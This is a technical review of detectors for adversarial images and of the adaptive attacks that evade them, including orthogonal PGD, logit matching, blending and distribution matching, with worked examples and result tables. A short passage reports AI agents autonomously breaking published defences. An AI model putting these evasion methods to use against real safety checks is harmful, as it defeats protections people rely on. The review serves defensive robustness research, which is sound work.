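Suppose the target class, dog, has a logit of 6 and the next-highest class has 4. If the detector's output D is 0.5, the eleventh logit is 9 and the picture counts as adversarial. If D is −0.5, the eleventh logit is 3 and the picture is classified as a dog. The attacker can run the usual Carlini-Wagner attack on all eleven classes, where dog must beat the other ordinary classes and "adversarial". Setting κ, the required lead, to 1.39 would also satisfy a margin test like SafetyNet's.

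The kernel density detector measures how closely the training pictures of the predicted class surround an input in the last hidden layer, and flags inputs in sparse regions. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner added a separate penalty term to their attack, which fell to zero once the input was in a denser region than half the training pictures. They first found an example that fooled the classifier, then adjusted it until it passed the detector.

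Their first attack on a detector based on dropout failed. This detector runs the network about 30 times with random units switched off and flags the picture if the answers vary. The attack treated this variation as an eleventh class, but the detector still caught 60% of the attempts. The detector calculates the variation from probabilities, which can change by orders of magnitude while the logits change little, so no single weight in the loss suited the whole search. The attackers then averaged the ordinary loss over several versions of the network, each with random units switched off, to make them all give the target label, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time.

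The mean L2 size of the change shows how much each detector cost a perfect-knowledge attacker:

| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network reading the picture | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout variation | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
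| Dropout variation | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

People could begin to notice changes of 3.7 or 3.8 on the handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, the changes remained imperceptible even with the fivefold increase for the dropout detector. Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

Of the ten detectors, kernel density is the closest to SafetyNet's activation detector, since both compare late activations with stored ones using a similar exponential function. Kernel density failed on CIFAR-10, where the nearest adversarial example lay in a denser region than the original for 80% of the images. SafetyNet differs in using coarse codes, but kernel density's failure is still a reason to test SafetyNet against a stronger attack before trusting its figures.

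A high margin can also help an attacker fool a detector they can't see. When Carlini and Wagner attacked a copy of the inner-layer detector, 84% of the examples that barely crossed the class boundary also fooled the original. High-margin examples fooled it 98% of the time, but they required 28% more change to the picture.

### The weakness of a weighted sum

The usual way to attack a classifier and a detector together is to minimize

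classifier loss + λ × detector score

within the budget, where λ sets how much the detector matters. The sum can lead the attacker to the wrong picture. Suppose the attacker needs both terms below zero and has a choice of three pictures:

| Picture | Classifier loss | Detector score | Sum, λ = 0.5 | Sum, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still a cat, easily passes the detector | 2 | −5 | −0.5 | −3 | −5.5 |
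| Clearly a dog, flagged | −5 | 3 | −3.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Barely a dog, barely passes | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | −1.25 |

Only the last picture fools both the classifier and the detector, and it never has the lowest sum, whatever the value of λ. The flagged dog has a lower sum when λ is below 1.29, and the unflagged cat does when λ is above 0.56. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call this *perturbation waste* in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. The attack uses its perturbation budget to beat one test by far more than necessary while failing the other.

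Stopping each term at zero, as in the attack on kernel density, fixes this example, since only the last picture would then have a sum of zero. The attacker must still choose λ, because the gradients of the two terms can differ greatly in size, and a value that balances them at the start of the search may not balance them later.

SafetyNet's results look as though something like this happened. In the L2 attack on CIFAR-10, 51% of the attacked images passed the activation detector but were still classified correctly. Most clean images also pass the detector and are classified correctly, so the figures don't show whether the attack concentrated on the detector or achieved very little.

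### Orthogonal projected gradient descent

Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the sum with a *selective* attack, in which each step works on only one term. Until the picture has the target label, each step lowers the classifier's loss. After that, each step lowers the detector's score. If the picture loses the target label, the attack goes back to lowering the classifier's loss.

The gradients of the classifier's loss and the detector's score often point in nearly opposite directions, so a step against one can undo the previous step against the other. The *orthogonal* attack first removes the part of each step that would affect the other term. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, the classifier's loss has the gradient (3, 1), and the detector's score has the gradient (−1, 1). When the attacker takes a step against the classifier, the attack removes the part of (3, 1) that lies along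 (−1, 1). This leaves (2, 2), a direction that doesn't change the detector's score to first order.

1. Multiply the gradients entry by entry and add: 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2.
2. Divide by the squared length of the detector's gradient, which is 2. The result is −1.
3. Multiply the detector's gradient by −1. This gives (1, −1), the component of (3, 1) along the detector's gradient.
4. Subtract it: (3, 1) − (1, −1) = (2, 2).

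Suppose the gradient of the classifier's loss is (3, 1) and the gradient of the detector's score is (−1, 1). Subtracting from the first gradient its component along the second leaves (2, 2), which is at right angles to (−1, 1). The attacker moves against the gradient to lower the loss. A step of −0.1 × (3, 1) would lower the classifier's loss by 1.0 but raise the detector's score by 0.2, while a step of −0.1 × (2, 2) lowers the loss by 0.8 and leaves the detector's score unchanged. These changes are only approximate when the functions are curved, and the subtraction would leave nothing if the gradients were exact opposites. Real images have thousands of inputs, so some direction normally remains.

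They tried both attacks on four published detectors that nobody had broken. The honeypot defence trains a network with planted patterns that attacks tend to find, then looks for traces of those patterns in the activations. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the activations of the classifier's dense layers. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's prediction with that of a second network that applies a wavelet transform to the image. The last detector uses steganalysis, the search for hidden messages, to find disturbed statistics in neighbouring pixels. They attacked this detector on ImageNet rather than CIFAR-10.

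The table shows the share of targeted attacks that fooled both the classifier and the detector when the detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of clean pictures. A budget of 0.01 is about 2.6 brightness steps.

| Detector | Original evaluation | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 100% |
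| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% | 100% |

The orthogonal attack was not always the better of the two, as the result for Dense Layer Analysis shows. For the steganalysis detector, Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the ensemble of simple classifiers with a small neural network and smoothed the pixel statistics to obtain gradients. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea behind the detector than against the exact published system. The inventors of the honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis confirmed that the attacks on their defenses worked.

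None of the four detectors requires a minimum logit margin. The selective and orthogonal attacks stop optimizing against the classifier as soon as the label changes, so their examples probably end up close to the decision boundary, where a test like SafetyNet's might catch them. An attacker could instead switch to the detector only once the target logit leads by 1.39. An evaluation of the classifier and detector together should measure whether enough budget would then remain to evade the detector.

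### How a weak attack flatters a defence

When an attack fails, either the defence works or the attack is poor. In *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020), Ma, Jiang and colleagues identified a way for attacks to fail even without a separate detector. Many attacks maximize a margin loss, the highest wrong logit minus the true logit, and one of these two terms can dominate.

In their illustration, the attacker can move a single input x from its starting value of 0 to anywhere between −2 and 2. As x increases from 0, the true logit falls by 3 per unit and the wrong logit falls by 1. The margin loss therefore rises by 2 per unit, so the attack moves right and ends at 2. If the wrong class wins only near −2, this attack fails, whereas an attacker who maximized only the wrong logit would have moved left and succeeded.

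Ma and colleagues' attack spends the first 20 of its 100 steps on one term of the margin loss, alternating terms between restarts, and the remaining steps on the full loss. On 11 of the 24 adversarially trained models they tested, it reduced measured accuracy by more than one percentage point compared with the best other single attack. One CIFAR-10 model, trained by a method called Bilateral, kept 61.2% accuracy under PGD but only 39.4% under the new attack. Running PGD from 100 starting points, with 400 steps each, barely made it more effective.

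Label smoothing, a common training technique, can cause the problem. It trains a network to give the true class somewhat less than full probability and to share the rest among the other classes. An ordinary network trained this way appeared to keep 7.9% accuracy under PGD, but the new attack reduced its accuracy to 0.06%.

These gaps mostly disappear when evaluators combine several good attacks. AutoAttack, a standard collection of four, measured 36.6% for the Bilateral model, and a collection that included the new attack measured 36.5%. But AutoAttack tests classifiers, and Bryniarski and colleagues note that automated attacks like it are generally hard to apply to detectors. The loss for a detector also has an extra term that can dominate, so evaluations of detectors are, if anything, more prone to the same mistake.

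### Testing the attack

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose checking the attack on a problem that has a known solution. Their *binarization test* works like this:

1. Take a clean picture and make random altered versions of it, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its limit.
2. Keep the network's layers except the last, and train a new last layer that gives the clean picture and the inner versions one label and the versions at the limit another.
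3. Check that the new network gets all of them right. Each version at the limit is now an adversarial example for the clean picture.
4. Run the original attack on the new network and see whether it finds any adversarial example. Repeat with other pictures.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the pictures. The evaluator also tries random search, because passing the test means little if random guesses would pass it too.

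When a defense includes a detector, the attack must be tested on planted examples in two ways. In the regular version, the detector must accept the planted examples. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this version if the detector rarely flags anything, so in an inverted version the attack must find examples that the detector flags. For SafetyNet, an evaluator could plant examples that satisfy both the activation detector and the margin threshold.

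Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, three of them detectors, and 11 of the evaluations failed. In one of these, the attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. The evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack got a perfect score on the test, and the defence's accuracy under attack dropped from the reported 60% to 1% or less. For a detector by Yang and colleagues, the original attack did not account for the detector and scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack, which made the picture's internal features resemble those of an unflagged picture, scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

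Passing the test doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound, since two flawed ones passed. One of them pushed each picture away from the label the network had predicted instead of from the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. An attack can also fail the test and still break a defence, as Bryniarski and colleagues' attack on the honeypot did.

### Automating adaptive attacks

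The dropout detector shows why designing an adaptive attack takes skill. The first attack seemed reasonable but failed, and someone had to work out why. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated and always need tuning to the particular defence, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen of the defences they studied.

At the time, software could run an attack but a person had to design it. Language models that write and run code can now do some of the design work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models could, without human help, break published defences against adversarial examples. Their agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. These results are from March 2025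 and are weak evidence of what newer models can do.

Later evidence is mixed and comes from attacks on language models rather than image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human experts were still breaking defences that existing automated attacks could not. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working without human intervention devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

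The 2020 claim still seems right about fixed attack programs, since none is known to work on every defence, but it is no longer true that only people can do the tuning. For now, an automated attack's failure to break a detector is weak evidence that the detector is sound, especially if nobody has checked that the attack can find an example known to exist.

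## Noise-stability detectors and attacks that copy natural logits

A logit margin is calculated from the network's scores for a single picture. A defender can also add random noise to the picture, run the network again and measure how much the margin changes. If the attacker tuned the change to one precise arrangement of pixels, a little noise might spoil it, even if the margin was large. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) describes a detector based on this idea and reports that it caught 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10 while flagging fewer than 1% of clean pictures.

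### Measuring how the logits move

The test compares the predicted class, y, with every other class, z, in turn:

1. Compute the logit of z minus the logit of y for the picture as received. The result is negative, because y won.
2. Add random noise and compute the same difference again. Subtract the first difference from the second, and average the result over many samples of noise. A positive average means that noise moves the picture towards z.
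3. Normalize this shift. Subtract the mean shift that natural pictures of class y show for the same pair of classes, then divide by the standard deviation.
4. Flag the picture if the normalized shift reaches the threshold for that pair. The thresholds keep false positives at a chosen rate, such as 1%.

Suppose the network labels a picture a dog, with logits of 9 for dog and 4 for cat. The difference, cat minus dog, is −5. With noise, the average logits are 7 and 5, so the difference is −2 and the shift is +3. If natural dog pictures shift towards cat by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the normalized shift is (3 − 0.5) / 0.8, or about 3.1. A test with a threshold of 2.5 would flag the picture. The test needs a separate mean and standard deviation for each pair of classes because a network confuses some pairs more readily than others.

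The class whose normalized shift exceeds its threshold by the most also serves as a guess at the original label. Roth and colleagues improved on this guess by training a small classifier on these shifts. On their best CIFAR-10 network, the classifier gave the right label for 92.7% of attacked pictures, compared with 2.6% for the network alone.

Noise moves attacked pictures in a consistent direction partly because they lie close to their originals. In a typical PGD attack at 8/255, the distance to the original was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other picture in the dataset. Roth and colleagues found that the original class surrounds an attacked picture on most sides, which they call an adversarial cone. Noise therefore raises the original class's probability, but usually not enough to make it the top class again, so adding noise and reclassifying the picture would not reliably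 recover the correct label.

They also found that the average L2 distance to the nearest boundary was 0.37 for attacked pictures and 0.27 for natural ones. This ruled out the simpler explanation that attacked pictures lie nearer to a boundary, in which case measuring distance would have been enough to detect them.

These are some of the detection rates, with PGD budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet:

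| Dataset | Network | Clean pictures flagged | Attacked pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | Inception v3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

Roth and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. At each step, they averaged the attack's loss over 100 noisy copies of the picture, so that the wrong label would survive the noise. The detector still caught 71.4% of these attacks on the wide ResNet, with a false positive rate of 4.5%. The averaging attack was the most effective of the adaptive attacks they tried, which included one that followed the gradient of the test itself.

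### Why a high margin fails the test

Later in 2019, *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran) tested the detector on a ResNet-56 network with 92.7% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacks were targeted and used 50 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255, and the detector made 256 noisy copies of each image. The first attack used the Carlini-Wagner loss with κ = 50. At a noise level of 0.1 (on a pixel scale from −1 to 1), the detector caught 96.6% of these examples with a 1% false positive rate. A rule that rejects only low margins would presumably have accepted nearly all of them.

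Tramèr and colleagues, who analysed the same detector in 2020, explain why such attacks fail by splitting its statistic into two parts. Before normalization, the shift towards class z is equal to

(lead of y over z without noise) − (average lead of y over z with noise)

So the test measures how much of its lead the predicted class loses. Some invented numbers show how different attacks fare:

| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Lead lost |
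|---|---|---|---|
| Natural dog | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Attack that stops at the boundary | 0.5 | −3 | 3.5 |
| Attack that maximizes the margin | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Attack that copies natural logits | 6 | 5 | 1 |

An adversarial example just past the decision boundary has only a small logit margin to lose, but noise easily flips its label. When an attack maximizes the margin instead, the label survives noise, but the margin shrinks far more in absolute terms than a natural image's does. Roth and colleagues averaged the attack over noise, which increases the margin under noise but doesn't stop the margin without noise from growing abnormally large. To evade detection, an attack needs margins typical of natural images both with and without noise.

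The results at the highest noise level fit this account. Hosseini and colleagues tried noise with a standard deviation of 10 on the same scale from −1 to 1, which pushes about 92% of the colour values to one end or the other. Almost nothing of the picture survives, so the network's average logits with noise should be nearly the same for every input. The statistic is then the lead without noise minus something close to a constant, and the test in effect flags any input whose margin is too high. It caught 96.9% of the κ = 50 attacks at 1% false positives.

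### Logit matching

Instead of asking for the largest possible lead, an attacker can ask for the logits that a natural picture of the target class would have. This is *logit matching*. In the version by Hosseini and colleagues, the attacker first collects natural pictures that the network assigns to the target class t. Let h be the average of their logits, and h′ the average of their logits with noise. The attacker then changes the picture x, within the budget, to minimize

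0.25 × ‖f(x) − h‖ + 0.75 × ‖f(x + δ) − h′‖

where f gives the full list of logits, δ is random noise and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length.

Suppose natural dog pictures have average logits of 3 for cat, 9 for dog and −2 for truck. An attacked picture with logits of 0, 30 and −5 has a large dog margin but is 21.4 away from these averages. One with logits of 2, 8 and −1 is only 1.7 away. The loss is lower for the second picture, although its margin is much smaller. On CIFAR-10, the attacker can adjust 3,072 input values to match ten logits, which leaves plenty of freedom to match the logits under added noise as well.

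Hosseini and colleagues tried the attack on two detectors. One was the original statistical test. The other was a small neural network that read the picture's logits and its average logits with noise, and could learn any pattern in them that separated attacked pictures from clean ones. These are the shares of attacks each detector caught at a noise level of 0.1, with the false positive rate in brackets:

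| Attack | Statistical test (1%) | Statistical test (5%) | Neural detector (1%) | Neural detector (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 96.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Same loss, averaged over noise | 3.6% | 48.8% | 74.9% | 93.5% |
| Logit matching | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

Averaging over noise almost defeated the statistical test at the stricter threshold, but it did much worse at other noise levels. With a standard deviation of 1, the test caught 58.4% of those attacks at 1% false positives. Logit matching worked at all four noise levels, and neither detector ever caught more than 2.2% of its attacks. The detectors flagged 5% of clean pictures at the setting that produced that 2.2%, so they flagged attacked pictures less often than clean ones.

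Tramèr and colleagues independently developed almost the same attack. They copied the logits of a single natural picture from another class instead of a class average, and they attacked the wide ResNet for which Roth and colleagues had claimed 71.4% detection. When the attack ignored noise, the detector caught 17% of the adversarial examples. A version of the detector that combined ten sources of noise caught 10%, because each of its tests had to be more lenient to keep the overall false positive rate fixed. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the matching loss over noise, detection fell to 0%, and every attack still fooled the classifier. Roth and colleagues' adaptive attack had also averaged over noise, but it failed because its loss rewards an excessive logit margin.

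### Training a detector on the new attack

A defender can train a detector to recognize logit-matched examples. Hosseini and colleagues did this with the same small neural network, and it caught 62.7% of logit-matching attacks at a 5% false positive rate. The copied logits were still distinguishable from natural ones. One likely reason is that the attack pulls every picture towards the same class average, while natural pictures vary around it.

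The attacker then added the new detector to the loss, with a weight of 0.25 on logit matching and 0.75 on making the detector output "benign". Detection fell from 62.7% to 1.7%, and every attack caused a misclassification.

Hosseini and colleagues next ran 25 rounds in which they used the adaptive attack on the current detector, then trained the detector further on 1,000 of the new adversarial examples and 1,000 clean images. The final detector caught 83.1% of ordinary logit-matching attacks at a 5% false positive rate, but only 2.9% of new attacks aimed at it. They concluded that logit statistics can't be used to detect adversarial examples.

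The final detector was a small network trained on only 1,000 clean pictures per round, so it may have failed for lack of capacity or data. A larger detector might take longer to defeat. But no detector that uses only the logits, with and without noise, can do better than guessing if an attacker can give altered pictures the same joint distribution of those logits as natural pictures. The experiment shows only that the attacker could remove every difference the detector learned in 25 rounds of training, not that an attacker can match the distribution exactly.

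### Stable under noise, yet easy to flip

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, built a detector that would catch a picture pushed far into the wrong class. They start from two properties of natural pictures. Random noise seldom changes a natural picture's label, but a deliberate attack can change it with a very small perturbation. The detector therefore applies three tests and flags the picture if it fails any of them:

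- *Noise.* Add Gaussian noise and add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities. The total must be small.
- *Targeted attack.* Run an attack on the picture towards another class and count the gradient steps until the label changes. The count must be low.
- *Untargeted attack.* Do the same with any wrong class allowed.

These demands conflict. An attacked picture that has only just crossed a boundary is easy to flip again but sensitive to noise. Moving it further in makes it less sensitive to noise but increases the number of steps needed to flip it. Yu and colleagues observed this conflict on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-101 network. An attack that ignored the detector was easy to catch with the noise test. An attack that also minimized the effect of noise began to pass that test after about 100 attack steps, but the number of steps needed to flip the picture began to rise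 at almost the same point. After 400 attack steps, the middle ranges of that number for natural and attacked pictures barely overlapped.

A picture can be both stable under noise and easy to flip, as natural pictures are, even though these two demands pull in opposite directions. In the linear cat-and-dog classifier from earlier, a random change of 8/255 to every input typically moves the margin by about 0.035, while an attack of the same size moves it by 1.93. Any picture with a margin between roughly 0.1 and 1.9, natural or attacked, therefore meets both demands, so in this linear case they amount to accepting a middle range of margins. A real network could leave an attacker less room, and experiments are needed to find out whether it leaves enough.

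Yu and colleagues tested their detector with an attack that minimized a sum of four terms. One made the picture look like the target class, one reduced the effect of noise, and the other two encouraged the label to change after a single gradient step. The budget was 0.1 in the maximum norm, or 25.5 brightness steps, which often distorts a picture visibly. These are the detection rates for the PGD version on ImageNet, with each row of tests set to 20% false positives:

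| Attack's learning rate | Noise test alone | Targeted test alone | All three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

The attacks that did best against the noise test did worst against the targeted one. Yu and colleagues took this as evidence that attackers face a fundamental trade-off, but the same pattern would be expected from an attack that combines several losses badly. Even if they are right, the protection was modest. In the worst case on ImageNet, the detector caught 49% of adversarial images at a 20% false-positive rate, and 26.4% at a 10% rate. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, it caught 37.4% at a 20% rate, and they advised against using it there because networks trained on CIFAR-10 tolerate much less noise. The tests also took about five seconds for each genuine ImageNet picture.

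### Meeting both demands by blending

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone could minimize all four terms at once. They also noticed that in some published results, attacks using the margin loss succeeded far more often than attacks using cross-entropy (over 32% versus 8.5% in one case), although the two normally differ by a few percentage points.

The explanation was in the code, which used the gradient itself, whereas standard PGD in the maximum norm uses only the sign of each gradient value. When the network is confident about a picture, the gradient of the cross-entropy nearly vanishes (it can fall below 0.00001), so a search that starts from that picture hardly moves. Yu and colleagues confirmed that they had left out the sign deliberately.

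The same choice affected the detector, which counted gradient steps to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. If steps shrink as confidence grows, a high count may mean only that the softmax has saturated. Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD.

Their own attack needs no combined loss. It finds a picture that is too confident and then backs off:

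1. Run 100 steps of standard PGD to make a high-confidence adversarial example.
2. Blend it with the original picture, half and half, and run the detector's tests on the blend.
3. If the blend withstands noise but takes too many steps to flip, move it closer to the original. If it flips easily but noise disturbs it, move it closer to the attacked picture.
4. Halve the interval each time until a blend passes both tests. If a blend fails both at once, start again with a new adversarial example.

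At the budget Yu and colleagues had chosen, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and none of the attacks were detected. The blends disprove the assumption that an attacked picture can't be both stable and easy to flip.

The first version of the search tried 1,000 evenly spaced blends, which was too coarse to find some solutions because the picture had to contain less than one part in 10,000 of the attacked version. At a budget of 25.5 brightness steps, that is a change of less than 0.003 steps. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so rounding would erase the change. An attacker who has to submit such files would need a different solution for those pictures.

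### Matching a whole set of natural pictures

Logit matching works on one picture at a time, and the copied logits can still form an unnatural pattern across many attacked pictures. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) studies detectors that take a set of pictures, assume that they are either all natural or all attacked, and compare the network's internal outputs for the set with its outputs for known natural pictures. This assumption makes the detectors less practical than ones that judge single pictures, but it gives them more evidence.

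The comparison uses a measure called the *maximum mean discrepancy*. It starts from a similarity between two pictures, which can be calculated from their outputs at one layer of the network with the same exponential function that SafetyNet uses. The squared discrepancy is

(average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If the average similarity is 0.5 within each set but 0.2 between them, the result is 0.6. If all three averages are 0.5, the result is 0, and the measure detects no difference.

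Kaya and colleagues first tried an attack that makes each picture's outputs at one layer resemble those of one natural picture. Tramèr and colleagues' logit matching is the same attack applied to the last layer. With sets of 100 pictures, detectors at most of the layers flagged more than 60% of the attacked sets, partly because pictures that are close at one layer can still be far apart at another.

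Their own attack alters 250 pictures together. It minimizes the cross-entropy for each picture's target class, plus a weight γ times the discrepancy between the attacked set and a set of natural pictures, summed over all layers. They attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255. With γ = 32, the attack fooled the classifier on 97% of the pictures. With sets of 100, the detectors flagged at most 3% at any layer, below their 5% false positive rate.

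Raising γ to 128 made the attacked sets even harder to detect, but only 58% of the pictures still fooled the classifier. At γ = 32, the two distributions were close but not identical, and the difference could be detected in large sets. SAMMD, the strongest set-level detector that Kaya and colleagues tested, caught 78% of attacked sets when it had 1,000 examples for tuning and another 1,000 for testing.

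Kaya and colleagues also tested their attack on the detector by Roth and colleagues, without adapting the attack to the detector's noise. To catch 95% of the attacked pictures, the detector had to flag 88% of the natural ones, compared with 95% for random guessing. To catch the same share of plain PGD attacks, it had to flag 56% of the natural pictures. This is much worse than the result Roth and colleagues had published, which was 99% detection with under 1% false positives. The networks and the attack settings differed, and either could account for the gap. Either way, the published figures seem to depend on the set-up even when the attacker ignores the detector.

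### How far the conclusion reaches

The direct evidence that logits can't separate attacked pictures from natural ones comes mainly from CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, on networks without special resistance to attack. Both logit-matching attacks on Roth and colleagues' detector were tested under these conditions. Neither was tested on the ImageNet networks at a budget of 2/255, where the detector's published results were best. The blending attack worked on ImageNet, but against a different detector and with a much larger budget.

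Copying natural logits takes more change than crossing the decision boundary, so the budget matters. In the linear example, a budget of 5 brightness steps is enough to fool the classifier but not to match the original cat image's margin. In a steeper network, the same budget could be enough for both.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a more general reason to distrust strong claims for detectors. Suppose a detector accepts natural pictures and rejects every wrongly labelled picture within a distance ε of them. Given a natural picture altered by at most ε/2, one could in principle search all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts. The search will succeed because the unaltered original is among them. Any picture it finds is within ε of the original, so its label must be right. The detector and the search together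 therefore form a classifier that resists attacks of size ε/2, although the search would be far too slow to use. By this reasoning, Tramèr found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any known. This makes it unlikely that a simple statistic had solved detection for an ordinary network, though it doesn't rule detection out.

Researchers have kept proposing detectors based on instability. Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, still describe adversarial examples as "always less robust", which logit-matched examples contradict, at least for logits under noise. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) does test its detector against the newer attacks, both logit matching and blending, and reports that it remained effective against examples close to the boundary. It also estimates that a 100-step attack on the detector itself would take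 more than four hours for each CIFAR-10 picture. This may discourage researchers from testing the detector thoroughly, but an attacker who needs only one picture could wait that long.

All these attacks are also white-box. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that nobody had yet studied how well the detector by Roth and colleagues resists black-box attacks.

An adversarially trained network may be a harder target, because its logits change less for a given change to the picture. Tramèr and colleagues expected that logit matching would probably not work on such a network, and left open how well the noise test would work on one. Kaya and colleagues tried their distribution-matching attack on an adversarially trained network with a budget of 0.03. 42% of the attacked pictures fooled the network, and SAMMD flagged 37% of sets of 300 pictures, compared with 6% for the ordinary ResNet-50. When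 they raised the budget to 0.07, 82% of the pictures fooled the network and SAMMD flagged 46% of the sets.

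## Logit margin as a measure of robustness in adversarially trained models

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, an attacker can change an ordinary network's classification of nearly every picture, so there are hardly any robust pictures for a detector to find. An adversarially trained network resists such attacks on some pictures but not others, and Ngnawé and colleagues use the logit margin to tell them apart. Their detector flags a picture when its logit margin is below a threshold, as the oldest attack detectors do. However, it is meant to find unaltered pictures whose classification a small change could flip, and it may not work on pictures that an attacker has already changed.

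### Margin consistency

A network is *margin-consistent* if ranking any two inputs by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin. With d_in for the input margin and d_out for the logit margin, the definition is

d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) if and only if d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂), for all inputs x₁ and x₂

The two margins don't have to be proportional. These four invented pictures satisfy the definition:

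| Picture | Input margin | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3/255 | 0.8 |
| Cat | 7/255 | 1.9 |
| Truck | 9/255 | 2.0 |
| Ship | 20/255 | 6.5 |

Suppose a defender wants to flag every picture whose classification could flip with a change of 8/255 or less. The dog and the cat are fragile by this standard, and the truck and the ship are robust. A rule that flags logit margins of 1.9 or less catches both fragile pictures and neither of the robust ones.

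Ngnawé and colleagues prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for such a threshold to exist for every budget ε and every finite set of inputs. It is sufficient because the defender can use the logit margin of the fragile input with the largest input margin as the threshold. In the table, this is the cat's logit margin of 1.9. Every other fragile input has an input margin no larger than the cat's, so by consistency its logit margin is no larger either. Every robust input has a larger input margin than the cat, so its logit margin is above the threshold.

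A detector that flags inputs with logit margins at or below a threshold can separate robust from vulnerable inputs at every perturbation budget only if logit margin ranks inputs in the same order as input margin, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Suppose picture A has an input margin of 10/255 and a logit margin of 2, while picture B has an input margin of 4/255 and a logit margin of 3. At a budget of 4/255, an attack can change the prediction for B but not for A, so the detector should flag only B. But any threshold high enough to flag B must be at least 3, so it also flags A.

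The proof is short because the theorem nearly restates the definition. The theorem is useful because it shows that a defender needs to check whether the two rankings agree on the inputs the detector will receive. The definition covers all inputs, including any that an attacker might construct, but the experiments measure agreement only on ordinary test images.

A network whose logits change slowly with the input can still fail to be margin-consistent. If the logit margin can change by at most 100 per unit of change in the input, a picture with an input margin of 0.02 has a logit margin of at most 2, and one with an input margin of 0.04 has at most 4. Their logit margins could still be 1.5 and 0.5, which reverses the order of the input margins.

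### Results on unaltered pictures

Ngnawé and colleagues took most of their networks from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained models, and trained a few themselves. They estimated input margins by running FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest change to an image that changes its predicted class, on all 10,000 test images without limiting the size of the change. As a check, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified with an estimated margin above 8/255 to the accuracy measured with AutoAttack for changes up to that size. These differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

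They measured margin consistency with the *Kendall rank correlation*. This is the share of all pairs of pictures that the two margins put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a correlation of 0.75 means that the margins put 87.5% of pairs in the same order, and a correlation of 0.28 means 64%.

| Networks | Budget | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection |
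|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.930 to 0.979 | 13% to 33% |
| 13 on CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.944 to 0.980 | 12% to 30% |
| Xu and colleagues' network, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83% |
| Ding and colleagues' network, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.28 | 0.675 | 83% |
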